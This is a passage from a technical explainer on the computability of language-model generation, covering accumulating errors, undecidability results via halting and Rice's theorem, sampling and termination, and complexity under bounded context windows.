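For q = 2, the formula simplifies to a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). The following calculation compares it with independent errors, setting both to 99 per cent accuracy at length 100:

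| Length | Independent errors | Accumulating errors, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 99% |
| 200 | 98% | 68% |
| 400 | 96% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 5% |

These numbers only illustrate the formula, but they show that accuracy can stay close to 100 per cent as tasks get longer and then fall quickly, so good results on short tasks can be misleading.

Raju and Netrapalli report that the formula fits most of their data well, with systematic deviations in some cases. The formula failed completely on one task but worked on a modified version of it. They describe their derivation as a physics-style argument rather than a rigorous one. A version in which the error grows with the square root of the length fits about as well, but its values of q are harder to interpret. The measurements therefore support the shape of the curve more strongly than the explanation. The models date from 2025, so newer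 ones may remain accurate over greater lengths.

They argue that a sharp drop in accuracy doesn't show that a model's reasoning has collapsed or that transformers can't express the task, because the model may be carrying out the right procedure with too much noise.

Accumulating errors might also explain the results of Qiao and colleagues. The agent does each calculation in a separate call that contains only two numbers and an operator, so attention errors have little text in which to build up. But it makes many calls, and a single wrong answer can still spoil the result.

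Checking or repeating steps can reduce this risk. If each step fails independently 0.1 per cent of the time, running it three times and taking the majority answer lowers the failure rate to about 3 in a million. The probability that 1,000 steps all succeed then rises from 37 per cent to about 99.7 per cent. Repeating a step doesn't help when the errors are systematic. Under greedy decoding, for example, a model that gets a prompt wrong once will get it wrong all three times.

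## Why no algorithm decides what unbounded generation will do

Since a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, undecidable questions about Turing machines translate into undecidable questions about generated text. The translation assumes greedy decoding, an unlimited context window and exact arithmetic. These transformers have constructed weights, so they don't make the errors that build up in trained models.

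### From halting to a single token

Suppose there were a program D that takes any transformer, any prompt and any token X, always finishes, and correctly reports whether the transformer ever generates X after that prompt. Anyone with D could then find out whether an arbitrary Turing machine M halts on a blank tape:

1. Read M's rule table and write out the weights of a transformer that records M's run, one token per step. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof is a recipe for this, so a program can do it for every M.
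2. Add a token X that stands for no step of M. Adjust the transformer so that it generates X, followed by the stop token, right after a token that records a halt, and never generates X otherwise.
3. Run D on this transformer, with the start token as the whole prompt.
4. If D reports "yes", M halts. If D reports "no", M runs for ever.

Halting is undecidable, so D can't exist. D has access to every weight of the transformer, so the proof also rules out any method that relies on examining the model's internals more closely.

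The transformer for the two-state busy beaver generates six step tokens and then X, which we can find out by running it, without D. Other small machines are much harder to decide. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) describes a 25-state machine that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and halts if one is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted since 1742, is that no such number exists. A machine with 25 states and two symbols has 50 rules, so the matching transformer's vocabulary needs at most 50 step tokens, plus a start token, X and a stop token. Deciding whether this transformer ever generates X would settle the conjecture.

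A practical check might run the model up to a token limit and report "never" if X hasn't appeared by then. Its "yes" answers are always right, but Kang and Kim prove that such a check wrongly reports "never" in infinitely many cases, even if it computes a new limit for each case. If it were wrong in only finitely many, adding a list of corrections would produce a check that decides an undecidable question.

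The budgets would also have to be enormous. In *Busy Beaver Updates*, Aaronson reports that Pavel Kropitz found a six-state machine that halts only after more steps than a tower of fifteen 10s (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on). The matching transformer has at most 12 different step tokens, but the number of step tokens it generates before it reaches X is larger than that tower. Let BB(n) be the largest number of steps that any n-state machine with two symbols takes on a blank tape before it halts. In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, Aaronson explains that BB(n) grows faster than any computable sequence. Otherwise one could compute a large enough number of steps for each n, run any n-state machine for that long and decide whether it halts, which no algorithm can do. Therefore, no formula can compute a budget from a model's size that is always large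 enough.

Similar results for language models predate the work on chain of thought. In *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2018) studied single-layer recurrent networks with rational weights that assign a probability to every finite string. Building on Siegelmann and Sontag's simulation, they proved that it is undecidable whether these probabilities add up to 1. The sum can be less than 1 because some of the probability may belong to texts that never end. It is also undecidable whether two networks assign the same probabilities, and no algorithm can find the most probable string for every network.

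If the probabilities are known to add up to 1, an algorithm can find the most probable string. It lists strings and adds up their probabilities until the probability left over is smaller than the highest found so far. But the length of the most probable string can exceed every computable bound.

### What varies and what stays fixed

"Will it ever generate X?" can refer to three different problems, depending on what an algorithm would have to handle.

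| What varies | What stays fixed | Does an algorithm exist? |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The prompt | No |
| The prompt | One universal model | No |
| Nothing | One model and one prompt | Yes, though perhaps nobody knows which one |

The reduction above varies the model and keeps the prompt fixed. It rules out a tool that can analyse every transformer, but it doesn't show that any particular transformer is hard to analyse.

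*Ask, and it shall be given* constructs a transformer with fixed weights that takes both a program and its input in the prompt. No algorithm can decide for every prompt whether this model ever generates the stop token, because that is the halting problem for a universal machine. The paper's main theorem isn't enough to show this, because it covers only inputs for which the program has an answer. The theorem alone would allow the model to stop with a meaningless answer when the program runs forever. The construction rules this out because the model writes out the program's steps and ends its output only if the program reaches its halt instruction.

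The queue system of Schuurmans and colleagues uses a trained model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. If the model always applies the system's 2,027 rules as it did in their test, and the queue can grow without limit, then no algorithm can tell, for every starting text, whether the system will reach the halting state.

For one model with one prompt, as for one machine with one input, the question has a single answer, so it is not undecidable. The same is true of any finite list of models and prompts, because some finite table contains all the right answers. However, the answer to a single question can be unprovable from a given set of axioms.

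### A true answer that set theory cannot prove

Because no algorithm can decide for every model whether it ever generates X, every reasonable set of axioms leaves some individual cases open. Suppose a theory proves only true statements about generated text, and an algorithm can list all its proofs. If the theory could prove "this model never generates X" whenever that is true, an algorithm could decide the question for every model by alternating between running the model and checking the listed proofs until either X or the proof appeared. That is impossible, so for some model, X never appears and the theory can't prove it.

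Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), whose axioms are enough for nearly all of ordinary mathematics, provides an explicit example. An algorithm can list every proof in ZF, so one can build a Turing machine Z that checks each proof in turn and halts if it finds one of a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Converting Z into a transformer gives a model that generates X only if ZF is inconsistent.

Most mathematicians believe ZF is consistent, in which case X never appears. But ZF can't prove that X never appears. ZF can prove that its own consistency is equivalent to Z running forever, so a proof in ZF that X never appears would give a proof in ZF that ZF is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out for any consistent theory of this kind. ZF can't prove that X does appear either, as long as it proves only true statements about what Turing machines do.

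According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* (2026), the smallest known machine whose behaviour ZF can't settle had 215 states as of 21 October 2026. Yedidia and Aaronson published the first explicit example, with 7,910 states, in May 2016. It relied on a result for which Harvey Friedman has published no proof, but later machines search for contradictions directly. The record stood at 432 states from August 2025 and fell four times between 11 and 21 October 2026. The discoverers of two of these four machines used ChatGPT. For each of the three smallest machines, the wiki links to a formal verification in Rocq, a program that checks proofs.

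A machine with 215 states and two symbols has 430 rules. The corresponding transformer therefore has a vocabulary of at most 433 tokens, and its prompt is a single start token.

The machines became smaller partly because they don't have to test every axiom. In correspondence about the 432-state machine, Ligocki and House explained that it and some earlier machines leave out the axiom of regularity, which excludes sets that contain themselves. Without this axiom, one can still define the collection of all sets built up step by step from the empty set, and prove that all the axioms, including regularity, hold within it. Any proof of a contradiction from the full axioms therefore translates into one from the remaining axioms. A similar translation handles the axiom of choice, so the machine halts if and only if the full theory is inconsistent. Ligocki also warned that the constructions up to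 432 states could contain small bugs because, as far as he knew, nobody had formally verified them.

Only a "never" answer can be true but unprovable here. If X does appear, the text up to that point is a finite calculation, and ZF can prove what happens in any finite calculation. Adding "ZF is consistent" as an axiom makes it easy to prove that this model never generates X. But the larger theory has its own machine that searches it for contradictions, and therefore its own model whose behaviour it can't settle. BusyBeaverWiki lists a 493-state machine for a theory much stronger than ZF.

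Nobody knows how simple such a model can be. The value of BB(5) has a verified proof that ZF can formalise, so five states are too few to stop ZF from determining BB. Aaronson has conjectured that 20 states are enough. All of these machines are designed to search for contradictions, so they are no evidence that the same problem arises for ordinary prompts to a trained model.

### Rice's theorem

Many questions about a model concern its answers rather than a particular token. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that nearly all questions of this kind are undecidable for programs in general. Each program computes a function from inputs to outputs, which has no value for inputs on which the program never finishes. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide whether a program has a property if the property meets two conditions:

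1. It depends only on the function. If two programs compute the same function, either both have the property or neither does.
2. It is not trivial. At least one program has the property and at least one does not.

A property that meets the first condition is called semantic. For a language model, we can treat the prompt as the input and the final answer, without the chain of thought, as the output. "Answers 4 when asked for 2 + 2" is then a nontrivial semantic property.

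The proof is another reduction from the halting problem:

1. Let N be a program that never finishes on any input, and suppose that N doesn't have the property. If it does, use the opposite property instead, because deciding one also decides the other.
2. By the second condition, some program q has the property.
3. For any Turing machine M, write a program r that first runs M on a blank tape and ignores the result. If M halts, r then runs q on its own input and returns q's answer.
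4. If M halts, r computes the same function as q and so has the property. If M runs for ever, r never answers, computes the same function as N and so lacks the property.
5. Anyone who could decide whether r has the property could therefore decide whether M halts.

In the arithmetic example, q can be a program that always answers 4. Then r answers 4 if M halts and otherwise never answers. The property is undecidable even though it concerns only one input. The theorem applies to transformers with unlimited generation because they can run any such program in their chain of thought.

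Being able to check each answer doesn't make the problem decidable either. *Tradeoffs in Metaprogramming* (Veldhuizen, 2006) studies programs that generate other programs and assumes that an algorithm can tell whether any given output is safe, for example free of type errors. Whether a generator produces only safe outputs is still undecidable. This is a semantic property, and it is nontrivial because a generator that always produces the same safe program has it and one that always produces the same unsafe program doesn't.

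Rice's theorem doesn't cover the text that a model generates on the way to its answer. Two models can give the same answer to every input, and so compute the same function, even if only one of them ever writes X in its chain of thought. This means "ever generates X" isn't a semantic property. We know it is undecidable from the reduction at the start of this section.

This gap matters even more for agents. An agent that deletes a file and then runs forever computes the same function as one that runs forever without doing anything, because neither returns a result.

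### The version for traces

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a version of Rice's theorem for actions. Its programs are Turing machines with an extra tape on which each symbol stands for an action, such as a command to a device or a call to an operating system. The machine can't erase or change anything on this tape. The sequence of actions a program performs on an input is its trace, which may be infinite and is defined even if the program never halts. The program's behaviour is the function that maps each input to the resulting trace.

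The theorem has the same form as Rice's. If a property depends only on a program's behaviour, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide which programs have it.

The proof is also nearly the same. N is now a program that never performs an action, and r simulates M on its work tapes before it acts like q. If M halts, r performs the same actions as q. If M runs forever, r never acts, just like N. As Amer and colleagues note, this works because r can run M without acting.

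Whether the theorem applies to generated text therefore depends on which tokens count as actions. A transformer runs one forward pass per token and must always generate something, so if every token is an action, it can't simulate M without acting. The property "the first token is A" then depends only on the trace and holds for some models but not others, yet a single forward pass decides it, so the theorem fails in this setting.

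But if only tool calls count as actions, the model can simulate M in its chain of thought without acting, and the theorem applies. For example, it is undecidable whether a model's first tool call will delete a file, because the chain of thought before that call can have any length. In a chat system that hides the chain of thought, the first word of the visible answer is undecidable for the same reason.

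### Sorting questions by their quantifiers

Some undecidable questions are harder than others. We can compare them by expressing each in terms of single generation steps. For a given model, prompt p and number t, an algorithm can generate t tokens and check whether the t-th is X, or whether it is the stop token. All the questions in this table are built from such checks.

| Question | Logical form | Class |
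|---|---|---|
| Does it generate X within 10,000 tokens of this prompt? | for some t up to 10,000 | decidable |
| Does it ever generate X after this prompt? | for some t | Σ1 |
| Does it never generate X after this prompt? | for every t | Π1 |
| Is there a prompt after which it generates X? | for some p, for some t | Σ1 |
| Does it stop on every prompt? | for every p, for some t | Π2 |

Kang and Kim explain that Σ, the sign for a sum, stands for "some" because an unlimited "some" works like an endless series of "or"s. Π, the sign for a product, stands for "every", which works like an endless series of "and"s. The letter shows the outermost quantifier, and the number shows how many blocks of unlimited quantifiers there are. Consecutive quantifiers of the same kind count as one block, so searching for both a prompt and a position is still Σ1.

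An algorithm can search for a prompt that makes the model generate X by running the model for one token on the first prompt, two tokens on each of the first two prompts, three tokens on each of the first three, and so on. The search eventually reaches every position for every prompt, so it finds X if any prompt leads to it. Amer and colleagues prove the corresponding result for programs with harmful actions. An algorithm can confirm every program that performs such an action on some input, but no algorithm can confirm every program that never does.

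Determining whether a model stops on every prompt is harder because, in general, no finite evidence can establish either answer. Suppose a model receives a positive whole number and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, until it reaches 1 and stops. Starting from 27, this takes 111 steps. The Collatz conjecture states that the process reaches 1 from every positive whole number, but nobody has proved it. Testing a million numbers wouldn't prove it, and finding a run that hasn't stopped yet wouldn't disprove it, because that run might still stop later.

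No algorithm can recognize every model that stops on all prompts without also accepting some that don't. To prove this, take any machine M and build a model that counts the tokens in its prompt and simulates M for that many steps. If M has not halted by then, the model stops, and otherwise it generates tokens for ever. This model stops on every prompt exactly if M never halts. An algorithm that recognized the models that always stop would therefore also recognize the machines that run for ever, which is impossible.

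For any Turing machine M, there is a model that ignores its prompt, simulates M, and stops when M halts. This model runs forever on some prompt exactly when M never halts. No algorithm can confirm that a machine never halts in every case where that is true, so no algorithm can do the same for models that run forever on some prompt.

Even a perfect halting checker wouldn't be enough to decide whether a model stops on every prompt. Checking prompts one by one would eventually find one on which the model runs for ever, if there is one, but otherwise the search would never end.

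Veldhuizen shows that a safety requirement's class depends on its exact wording. "Every answer that the program finishes is safe" is Π1, because one finished unsafe answer refutes it. "The program always finishes and gives a safe answer" is Π2, and as hard as any Π2 question. A program that never answers meets the first requirement but not the second.

### Questions that an algorithm can answer

Rice's theorem covers only nontrivial semantic properties. A property is trivial if every model has it or none does. For example, under greedy decoding, every model gives the same output each time it receives the same prompt. Whether a property is trivial depends on the models under consideration. If all of them are capped at 4,096 output tokens, they all stop on every prompt, so the answer to whether a given model always stops is "yes".

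Properties of the weights are not semantic, because models with different weights can compute the same function. A program can easily check such properties, for example whether a model has more than a billion parameters or whether all the weights in its third layer are zero. Some properties of the weights also guarantee something about the output. If the final layer always gives X a score of 0 and another token a score of 1, greedy decoding never selects X. A program can check the weights for this arrangement. The check is sound, but it rejects many models that never generate X for other reasons.

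Another option is to build only models that are certain to have the property. Veldhuizen asks when a restricted programming language can guarantee that every program in it has the property and still compute every function that some program with the property computes. He describes such a language for the property "produces only safe outputs". It accepts any program but replaces each unsafe output with a safe one, so programs that were already safe compute the same function as before. This requires an algorithm that can tell whether a single output is safe.

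No programming language can allow only programs that finish on every input and still express every function that such programs compute. If one could, an algorithm could list its programs. One could then write a program that takes a number n, runs the n-th program in the list on n, and returns a different answer. The new program always finishes, but it differs from the n-th program on input n, so no program in the list computes the same function. Any restriction that guarantees stopping therefore excludes some function that an unrestricted program can compute on every input.

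Properties of a bounded part of the output are decidable for any fixed prompt, and therefore for any finite set of prompts, though there may be far too many prompts to check. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ ten-token prompts.

Limiting the length of the output does not make the question decidable if the prompt can have any length. Suppose we give the transformer that records M's run a claimed record of such a run as its prompt. At each position, the transformer computes the token that should come next. A few more layers can check that these tokens match the ones in the prompt and that the last token records a halt. This gives us a transformer that generates X as its first token exactly if the prompt is a complete and correct record of M halting. Such a prompt exists only if M halts. So no algorithm can decide, for every transformer, whether some prompt makes X the next token, even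 though checking any one prompt takes a single forward pass.

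## What random sampling changes

The undecidability results so far assume greedy decoding. Under plain sampling, the software draws each token from the model's full probability distribution, which makes the question "can the model ever generate X?" easy to answer. Softmax gives a token with score s a probability proportional to e^s, which is positive however low s is. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) point out in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that every token therefore has a positive probability at every step, and so does every finite text. So any model can generate X as its first token, after any prompt.

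With random sampling, every model can generate X, so "can generate X" is a trivial property in the sense of Rice's theorem. The reduction from halting also fails, because the transformer that records a machine's run can generate X by chance whether or not the machine halts.

A token that scores 30 points below the best one has a probability of less than 1 in 10 trillion. With 32-bit numbers, rounding can turn the probability into zero when the gap reaches about 104 points. But small probabilities add up over many tokens. If X has a one in a trillion chance of appearing at each step, a service that generates a trillion tokens a day will produce it on about 63 per cent of days. The useful questions are therefore how likely X is to appear and how likely generation is to stop.

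### When generation is certain to stop

Suppose the stop token has a probability of at least ε at every step, whatever the text so far. The probability that generation continues past n tokens is then at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ,

which approaches zero as n grows, so generation stops with probability one. If ε is one in a million, about 6.9 million tokens bring the probability of still running down to 0.1 per cent. The average length is at most 1/ε, or a million tokens. An endless text remains conceivable, but all endless texts together have probability zero.

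Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, proved that every softmax transformer with a fixed number of layers stops with probability one. The proof shows that the stop token always has such a lower bound:

1. The vocabulary is finite, so the vectors that enter the first layer stay within fixed limits, provided the position encodings do too.
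2. Attention returns a weighted average of vectors, and an average can't go beyond the limits of what it averages, however long the text is. The rest of the layer is a continuous function of one position's vector, so its output also stays within fixed limits.
3. After the last layer, every token's score is therefore within fixed limits, and softmax gives the stop token at least some fixed positive probability.

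The weights give a lower bound on the stop token's probability, but it may be tiny. Suppose the final vector has 4,096 entries and layer normalisation gives it a length of 64. If the stop token's output vector is a distance of 1 from every other token's, its score can be up to 64 points below theirs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this guarantees a probability of only about 1.6 × 10⁻³³. Trained models usually make the stop token much more likely once an answer is complete, but that doesn't give a bound for every possible text.

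A positive probability of stopping at every step doesn't guarantee that generation ends if that probability can shrink towards zero. Du and colleagues describe a recurrent network that counts its steps and gives the stop token a probability of 1/(eᵗ + 1) at step t, starting from t = 0. The first three values are 50, 27 and 12 per cent. Generation eventually stops with a probability of about 70 per cent and otherwise runs forever.

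If the stop token's probability shrinks more slowly, generation can still be certain to stop. This holds whenever the probability at step t is at least f(t), for some function f whose values add up to infinity. For example, if the probability is 1/(t + 1), starting from t = 1, the chance of not stopping in the first n steps is 1/(n + 1), so generation stops with probability one, although its average length is infinite. Recurrent networks can behave in these ways because the number of operations that lead to the latest vector grows with the text, whereas a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

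### Approximating the probability of a bad output

Let p be the probability that a model generates X before it stops. With a known ε, an algorithm can calculate p to any desired accuracy δ:

1. Choose n large enough that (1 − ε)ⁿ is at most δ.
2. Go through all texts of up to n tokens, and add up the probabilities of those in which the last token is the first X.
3. Call the total S. The true probability p lies between S and S + δ, because the texts that run past n tokens have a total probability of at most δ.

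The same method works for any property that an algorithm can check on a finished text. However, for ε = one in a million, δ = 0.1 per cent and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it has to check about 10^34,500,000 texts.

If ε is unknown, the algorithm can list finished texts, as in the search for a most probable string, until their probabilities add up to more than 1 − δ. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) reports a related result for recurrent networks that are certain to stop. An algorithm can approximate the largest difference between the probabilities that such a network and a finite-state model assign to the same text. Approximating this difference is undecidable for recurrent networks in general.

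If we know ε, we know in advance how far to search. For example, we can bound the length of the most probable text, even though that length has no computable bound in general, as Chen and colleagues showed for recurrent networks. The empty text has a probability of at least ε, and a text of n tokens has a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the most probable text can't be longer than about ln(1/ε)/ε tokens. If ε is one in a million, the limit is about 13.8 million tokens.

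In practice, one can estimate p by running the model many times. About 38,000 runs are enough to estimate any probability to within one percentage point with 99.9 per cent confidence. The result is statistical evidence instead of a proof, and it is imprecise for rare outputs. Even if X never appeared in 38,000 runs, its probability could be about 1 in 13,000, because an output with that probability has a 5 per cent chance of not appearing in any of them.

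### Exact thresholds are still undecidable

One can test whether p is above 1 per cent by approximating it more and more closely. The approximation eventually shows whether p is above or below 1 per cent, unless p is exactly 1 per cent, in which case the calculation never settles the question. If either answer is acceptable when p is between, say, 0.9 and 1.1 per cent, the calculation can always finish, because an approximation to within 0.1 percentage points is enough.

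Without such a margin, no algorithm can answer the question for every model, even if the stop token has a known minimum probability. The proof uses the transformer from the previous section that checks whether a text is a complete and correct record of a Turing machine M halting. Its layers use hard attention and exact arithmetic, but we now sample from softmax at the output:

1. Give every token the same score. X and the stop token are then equally likely at each step, so the probability that X comes first is exactly 1/2.
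2. Change the model so that X's score rises by 1 whenever the text so far is a complete and correct record of M halting.
3. If M never halts, no such record exists, so p is still exactly 1/2.
4. If M halts, sampling has a positive chance of producing the record token by token. The higher score then makes X more likely, so p is greater than 1/2.

Anyone who could decide whether p is greater than 1/2 could therefore decide whether M halts.

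For the two-state busy beaver, the seven-token vocabulary consists of four step tokens, a start token, X and the stop token. The halting record has six tokens, so random sampling produces it with probability 1/7⁶, or 1 in 117,649. This raises p from 50 to about 50.00008 per cent. A machine with a vocabulary of the same size that halted after 1,000 steps would raise p by less than 10⁻⁸⁴⁵. The undecidable part of the question concerns differences like these, which are far too small to matter for estimating risk.

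Chen and colleagues used a similar idea to prove that comparing two recurrent networks exactly is undecidable. In their construction, the stop token has a 50 per cent probability at every step except the one where a simulated machine halts, when it rises to about 73 per cent. The comparison is therefore undecidable even if generation has at least a 50 per cent chance of stopping at each step.

### Simulating machines that make random choices

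A softmax transformer with fixed limits on its scores can't faithfully simulate a machine that never halts, because the transformer is certain to stop. This may seem to contradict the results on Turing completeness, including those that allow sampling. In *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Nowak, Svete and colleagues (2024) proved that transformers with a chain of thought can produce exactly the same probability distributions over outputs as probabilistic Turing machines, which choose at random among several rules according to fixed probabilities.

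Each token in the construction records one step of the machine, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's, and can also contain an output symbol. A simple program then removes everything except the output. The token must include the machine's state because two random choices can produce the same output symbol but lead to different states. The sampled token shows which choice the model made, so the model can continue from the right state. Several chains of thought may end in the same output, and the probability of that output is the sum of their probabilities.

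These transformers have unlimited precision and hard attention, and they calculate next-token probabilities with sparsemax instead of softmax. Sparsemax returns the set of probabilities closest to the scores, and can give a token a probability of exactly zero. For scores of 2, 0 and 0, softmax gives about 79, 11 and 11 per cent, while sparsemax gives 100, 0 and 0. The transformer can therefore rule out every step that the machine's rules don't allow, and it never generates the stop token if the machine never halts.

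Du and colleagues note that their proof doesn't cover sparse distributions of this kind, so the two results are compatible. Nowak and colleagues add that softmax would also work if infinite scores were allowed, since a score of minus infinity gives a probability of zero. But the scores would then no longer be bounded.

With finite scores, a softmax transformer can simulate a machine correctly for a long time. Consider the transformer from the previous section that searches for a contradiction in set theory and has a vocabulary of up to 433 tokens. If the correct token always scores 30 points higher than the others, the chance of a wrong token is at most about 4 in 100 billion at each step. The simulation has at least an even chance of running for 17 billion steps without an error. But if the machine never halts, sampling will, with probability one, eventually produce a wrong token. The model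 may then generate X even though set theory is consistent.

### Decoding rules that exclude unlikely tokens

Many systems don't sample from the full distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability exceeds p. Both rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. If either method excludes the stop token, its probability at that step is zero, and the lower bound ε no longer applies.

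Du and colleagues give a small example in which the next token depends only on the last one. The text always starts with "a". After each "a", the model continues with "a" at 70 per cent, "b" at 20 per cent and the stop token at 10 per cent. After each "b", it continues with "b" at 90 per cent and stops at 10 per cent. The decoding rule determines whether generation ends:

| Decoding rule | Choices after "a" | Choices after "b" | Does it stop? |
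|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | a, b or stop | b or stop | with probability one |
| Top-k, k = 2 | a or b | b or stop | with probability one |
| Top-p, p = 0.8 | a or b | b | never |
| Greedy | a | not reached | never |

Welleck and colleagues constructed a recurrent network that is certain to stop under plain sampling but always gives the stop token the lowest probability. Any decoding rule that excludes the least likely token makes this network run forever. They also tested a small version of GPT-2, a transformer from 2019, with greedy decoding, and about 38 per cent of its continuations reached the 500-token limit. Newer models may behave very differently.

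One remedy they propose is to keep the stop token in the candidate set at every step. Rescaling can only raise its probability, so the lower bound from plain sampling still holds. For greedy decoding, they suggest a different output layer that makes the stop token more likely with every step until it ranks first.

Whether the model will ever generate X can also become undecidable again if sampling excludes unlikely tokens. In the transformer that records a machine's run, we can scale up the scores until the correct token has a probability of more than 95 per cent. With 433 tokens, a score about 9.1 points above every other token's is enough. Top-p sampling with p = 0.95 then always picks the correct token, so the simulation makes no mistakes. For top-k sampling, we can give the vocabulary k interchangeable versions of every token, so that all k candidates have the same meaning. In both cases,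 the model generates X if and only if the machine halts.

Lowering the temperature means dividing all scores by a number below one before softmax. This makes unlikely tokens even less likely, but their probabilities stay positive as long as the temperature is above zero.

### How hard it is to decide whether a random process stops

When the stop token's probability has no positive lower bound, deciding whether generation stops with probability one can be harder than the ordinary halting problem. *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (Kaminski and Katoen, 2015) proves that deciding whether a coin-tossing program stops with probability one on a given input is Π2-complete. This makes it as hard as deciding whether an ordinary program halts on every input.

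Coin tosses can turn the question of whether a program halts on every input into a question about a single random run. Given any ordinary program Q, a new program can toss a coin until it gets heads, count the tails to get a number i, and run Q on the i-th input. Every i has a positive probability, so if Q fails to halt on even one input, the new program has a positive chance of running forever. It therefore stops with probability one exactly if Q halts on every input. For example, if Q is the halving-and-tripling procedure from the Collatz conjecture, the new program stops with probability one exactly if the conjecture is true.

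Nowak and colleagues showed that transformers with sparsemax can run all such programs. Softmax transformers with top-p sampling can too, because they can simulate a fair coin toss by giving two tokens equal scores far above all the others. Deciding whether these transformers stop with probability one is therefore also Π2-hard. Under plain sampling from softmax with bounded scores, a transformer always stops with probability one.

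Kaminski and Katoen also show that, in general, an algorithm can approximate a program's expected result from below but not from above. For the probability of generating X, every run that has already produced X adds to the lower estimate. An upper estimate also requires knowing how many of the unfinished runs might still produce X. Under plain sampling, the unfinished runs have a total probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, but top-k and top-p sampling can remove this limit.

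## Verification when context, precision or output length is bounded

The proofs of undecidability assume text that can grow without limit. No real system has room for that, so every property of a deployed model is decidable in principle, but the algorithms that decide them can be far too slow to use. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can certify the alignment of AI systems over unlimited inputs, but concedes that the theorem doesn't apply to models with fixed windows and finite precision. For those, Agarwal relies on a weaker result, that checking properties of ordinary feed-forward networks is NP-complete.

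### Why a fixed window makes questions decidable

Suppose a greedy model has a fixed window and no outside memory, and the oldest token drops out whenever the window is full. The next token then depends only on what is in the window. With 100,000 token types and a million positions, there are

100,000^1,000,000 = 10^5,000,000

possible full windows. If the model generates more tokens than that without stopping, some window must occur twice. From then on the model repeats itself forever, because the same window always leads to the same next token.

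To find out whether the model ever generates X, one can therefore run it until it stops or a window repeats. To detect a repeat without storing every earlier window, one can run two copies of the model, one twice as fast as the other, and compare their windows after each step. If the windows match, the model is in a loop, and the faster copy has already gone all the way round it.

This argument doesn't depend on precision, since a model that can read only finitely many texts is in effect a finite table. But some software reuses vectors computed while older tokens were still in the window, so the next token depends on those vectors too. There are still only finitely many combinations of text and vectors if each number has a fixed number of bits.

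External storage can make a system Turing complete only if the storage is unlimited. A one-terabyte disk holds 8 trillion bits and so has about 10^2,400,000,000,000 possible contents. An agent that saves notes on it is still a finite system, though one with far more possible states.

A model with deterministic decoding might have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of a million. If generation ends when the window is full, a million forward passes are enough to settle any question about its output on one prompt. If the window slides, the only general limit on how many tokens it can generate before a window repeats is the number of possible windows, 10^5,000,000. Generating that many tokens at a trillion per second would take about 10^4,999,980 years.

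Most runs will stop or repeat much sooner, but some take extremely long. A Turing machine that counts in binary on 300 squares of tape goes through 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, numbers before it runs out of space. Li and Wang's queue construction allows a transformer with fixed-size numbers and a window of about 300 tokens to do the same.

### One prompt and all prompts

The difficulty of a question depends on whether it concerns one prompt or all prompts, and on whether the output length is limited. The table shows the worst-case complexity of deciding whether a model that decodes greedily generates X. The size of the problem includes the model's weights, the context window's length and any token limit.

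| Prompts | Output | Method | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Token limit | Run the model | Polynomial time |
| All that fit in the window | Token limit | Search for a prompt that leads to X | NP-complete |
| One | No limit, sliding window | Run until a window repeats | PSPACE-complete |
| All that fit in the window | No limit, sliding window | Do the same for each prompt in turn | PSPACE-complete |

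NP is the class of problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. Here the solution is a prompt, and it is checked by running the model. As with NC1-complete problems, every problem in NP translates into any NP-complete one. The search for a prompt is NP-complete because a logical formula with many variables can be built into a model's weights. The prompt gives a true or false value for each variable, and the model generates X if these values make the formula true. Finding a prompt that leads to X then means finding values that make the formula true, which is the standard NP-complete problem.

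The last two questions are in PSPACE because the algorithm stores only a few windows at a time and can reuse that memory for each prompt. They are PSPACE-complete because Li and Wang's method turns any Turing machine with a memory limit into a transformer whose window is proportional to that limit. PSPACE-completeness is common for questions like these about systems whose description is much smaller than their number of possible states.

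Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete or PSPACE-complete problem. Theorists generally believe none exists, but they haven't proved it. These classes describe how the work of checking grows over a family of models, so a particular model may be much easier to verify.

### A single pass over inputs of any length

If the prompt can have any length, even the first generated token can be undecidable, as in the earlier example of the transformer that checks records of halting machines. Similar results hold for encoders, which read a complete input and accept or reject it, as a spam filter might, without generating any tokens. Every position in an encoder can usually attend to both earlier and later ones.

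*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether an algorithm can decide if a given encoder accepts any input. Many verification tasks reduce to checking whether such an input exists. For example, to prove that an encoder accepts a file only if every key is followed by a value, one can check whether it accepts any file in which a key is not followed by a value.

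The proof that the problem is undecidable uses a tiling puzzle. Row 0 has one tile, and each later row has one more than the row before. Certain tiles may not be next to each other or above one another, and the first and last tiles are given. Each row can describe a Turing machine's tape one step later than the row before, with the puzzle's rules enforcing the machine's rule table. No algorithm can therefore decide, for every such puzzle, whether it has a solution.

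The encoder reads the rows as one long text. Counting from 0, its tiles have these positions:

| Row | Positions in the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 6, 7, 8, 9 |

The tile at position k in row i has its neighbour in the next row at position k + i + 1. For example, the neighbour of the tile at position 4 is at position 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. The encoder checks the puzzle in four layers:

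1. The first two layers work out each tile's row and column from its position encoding.
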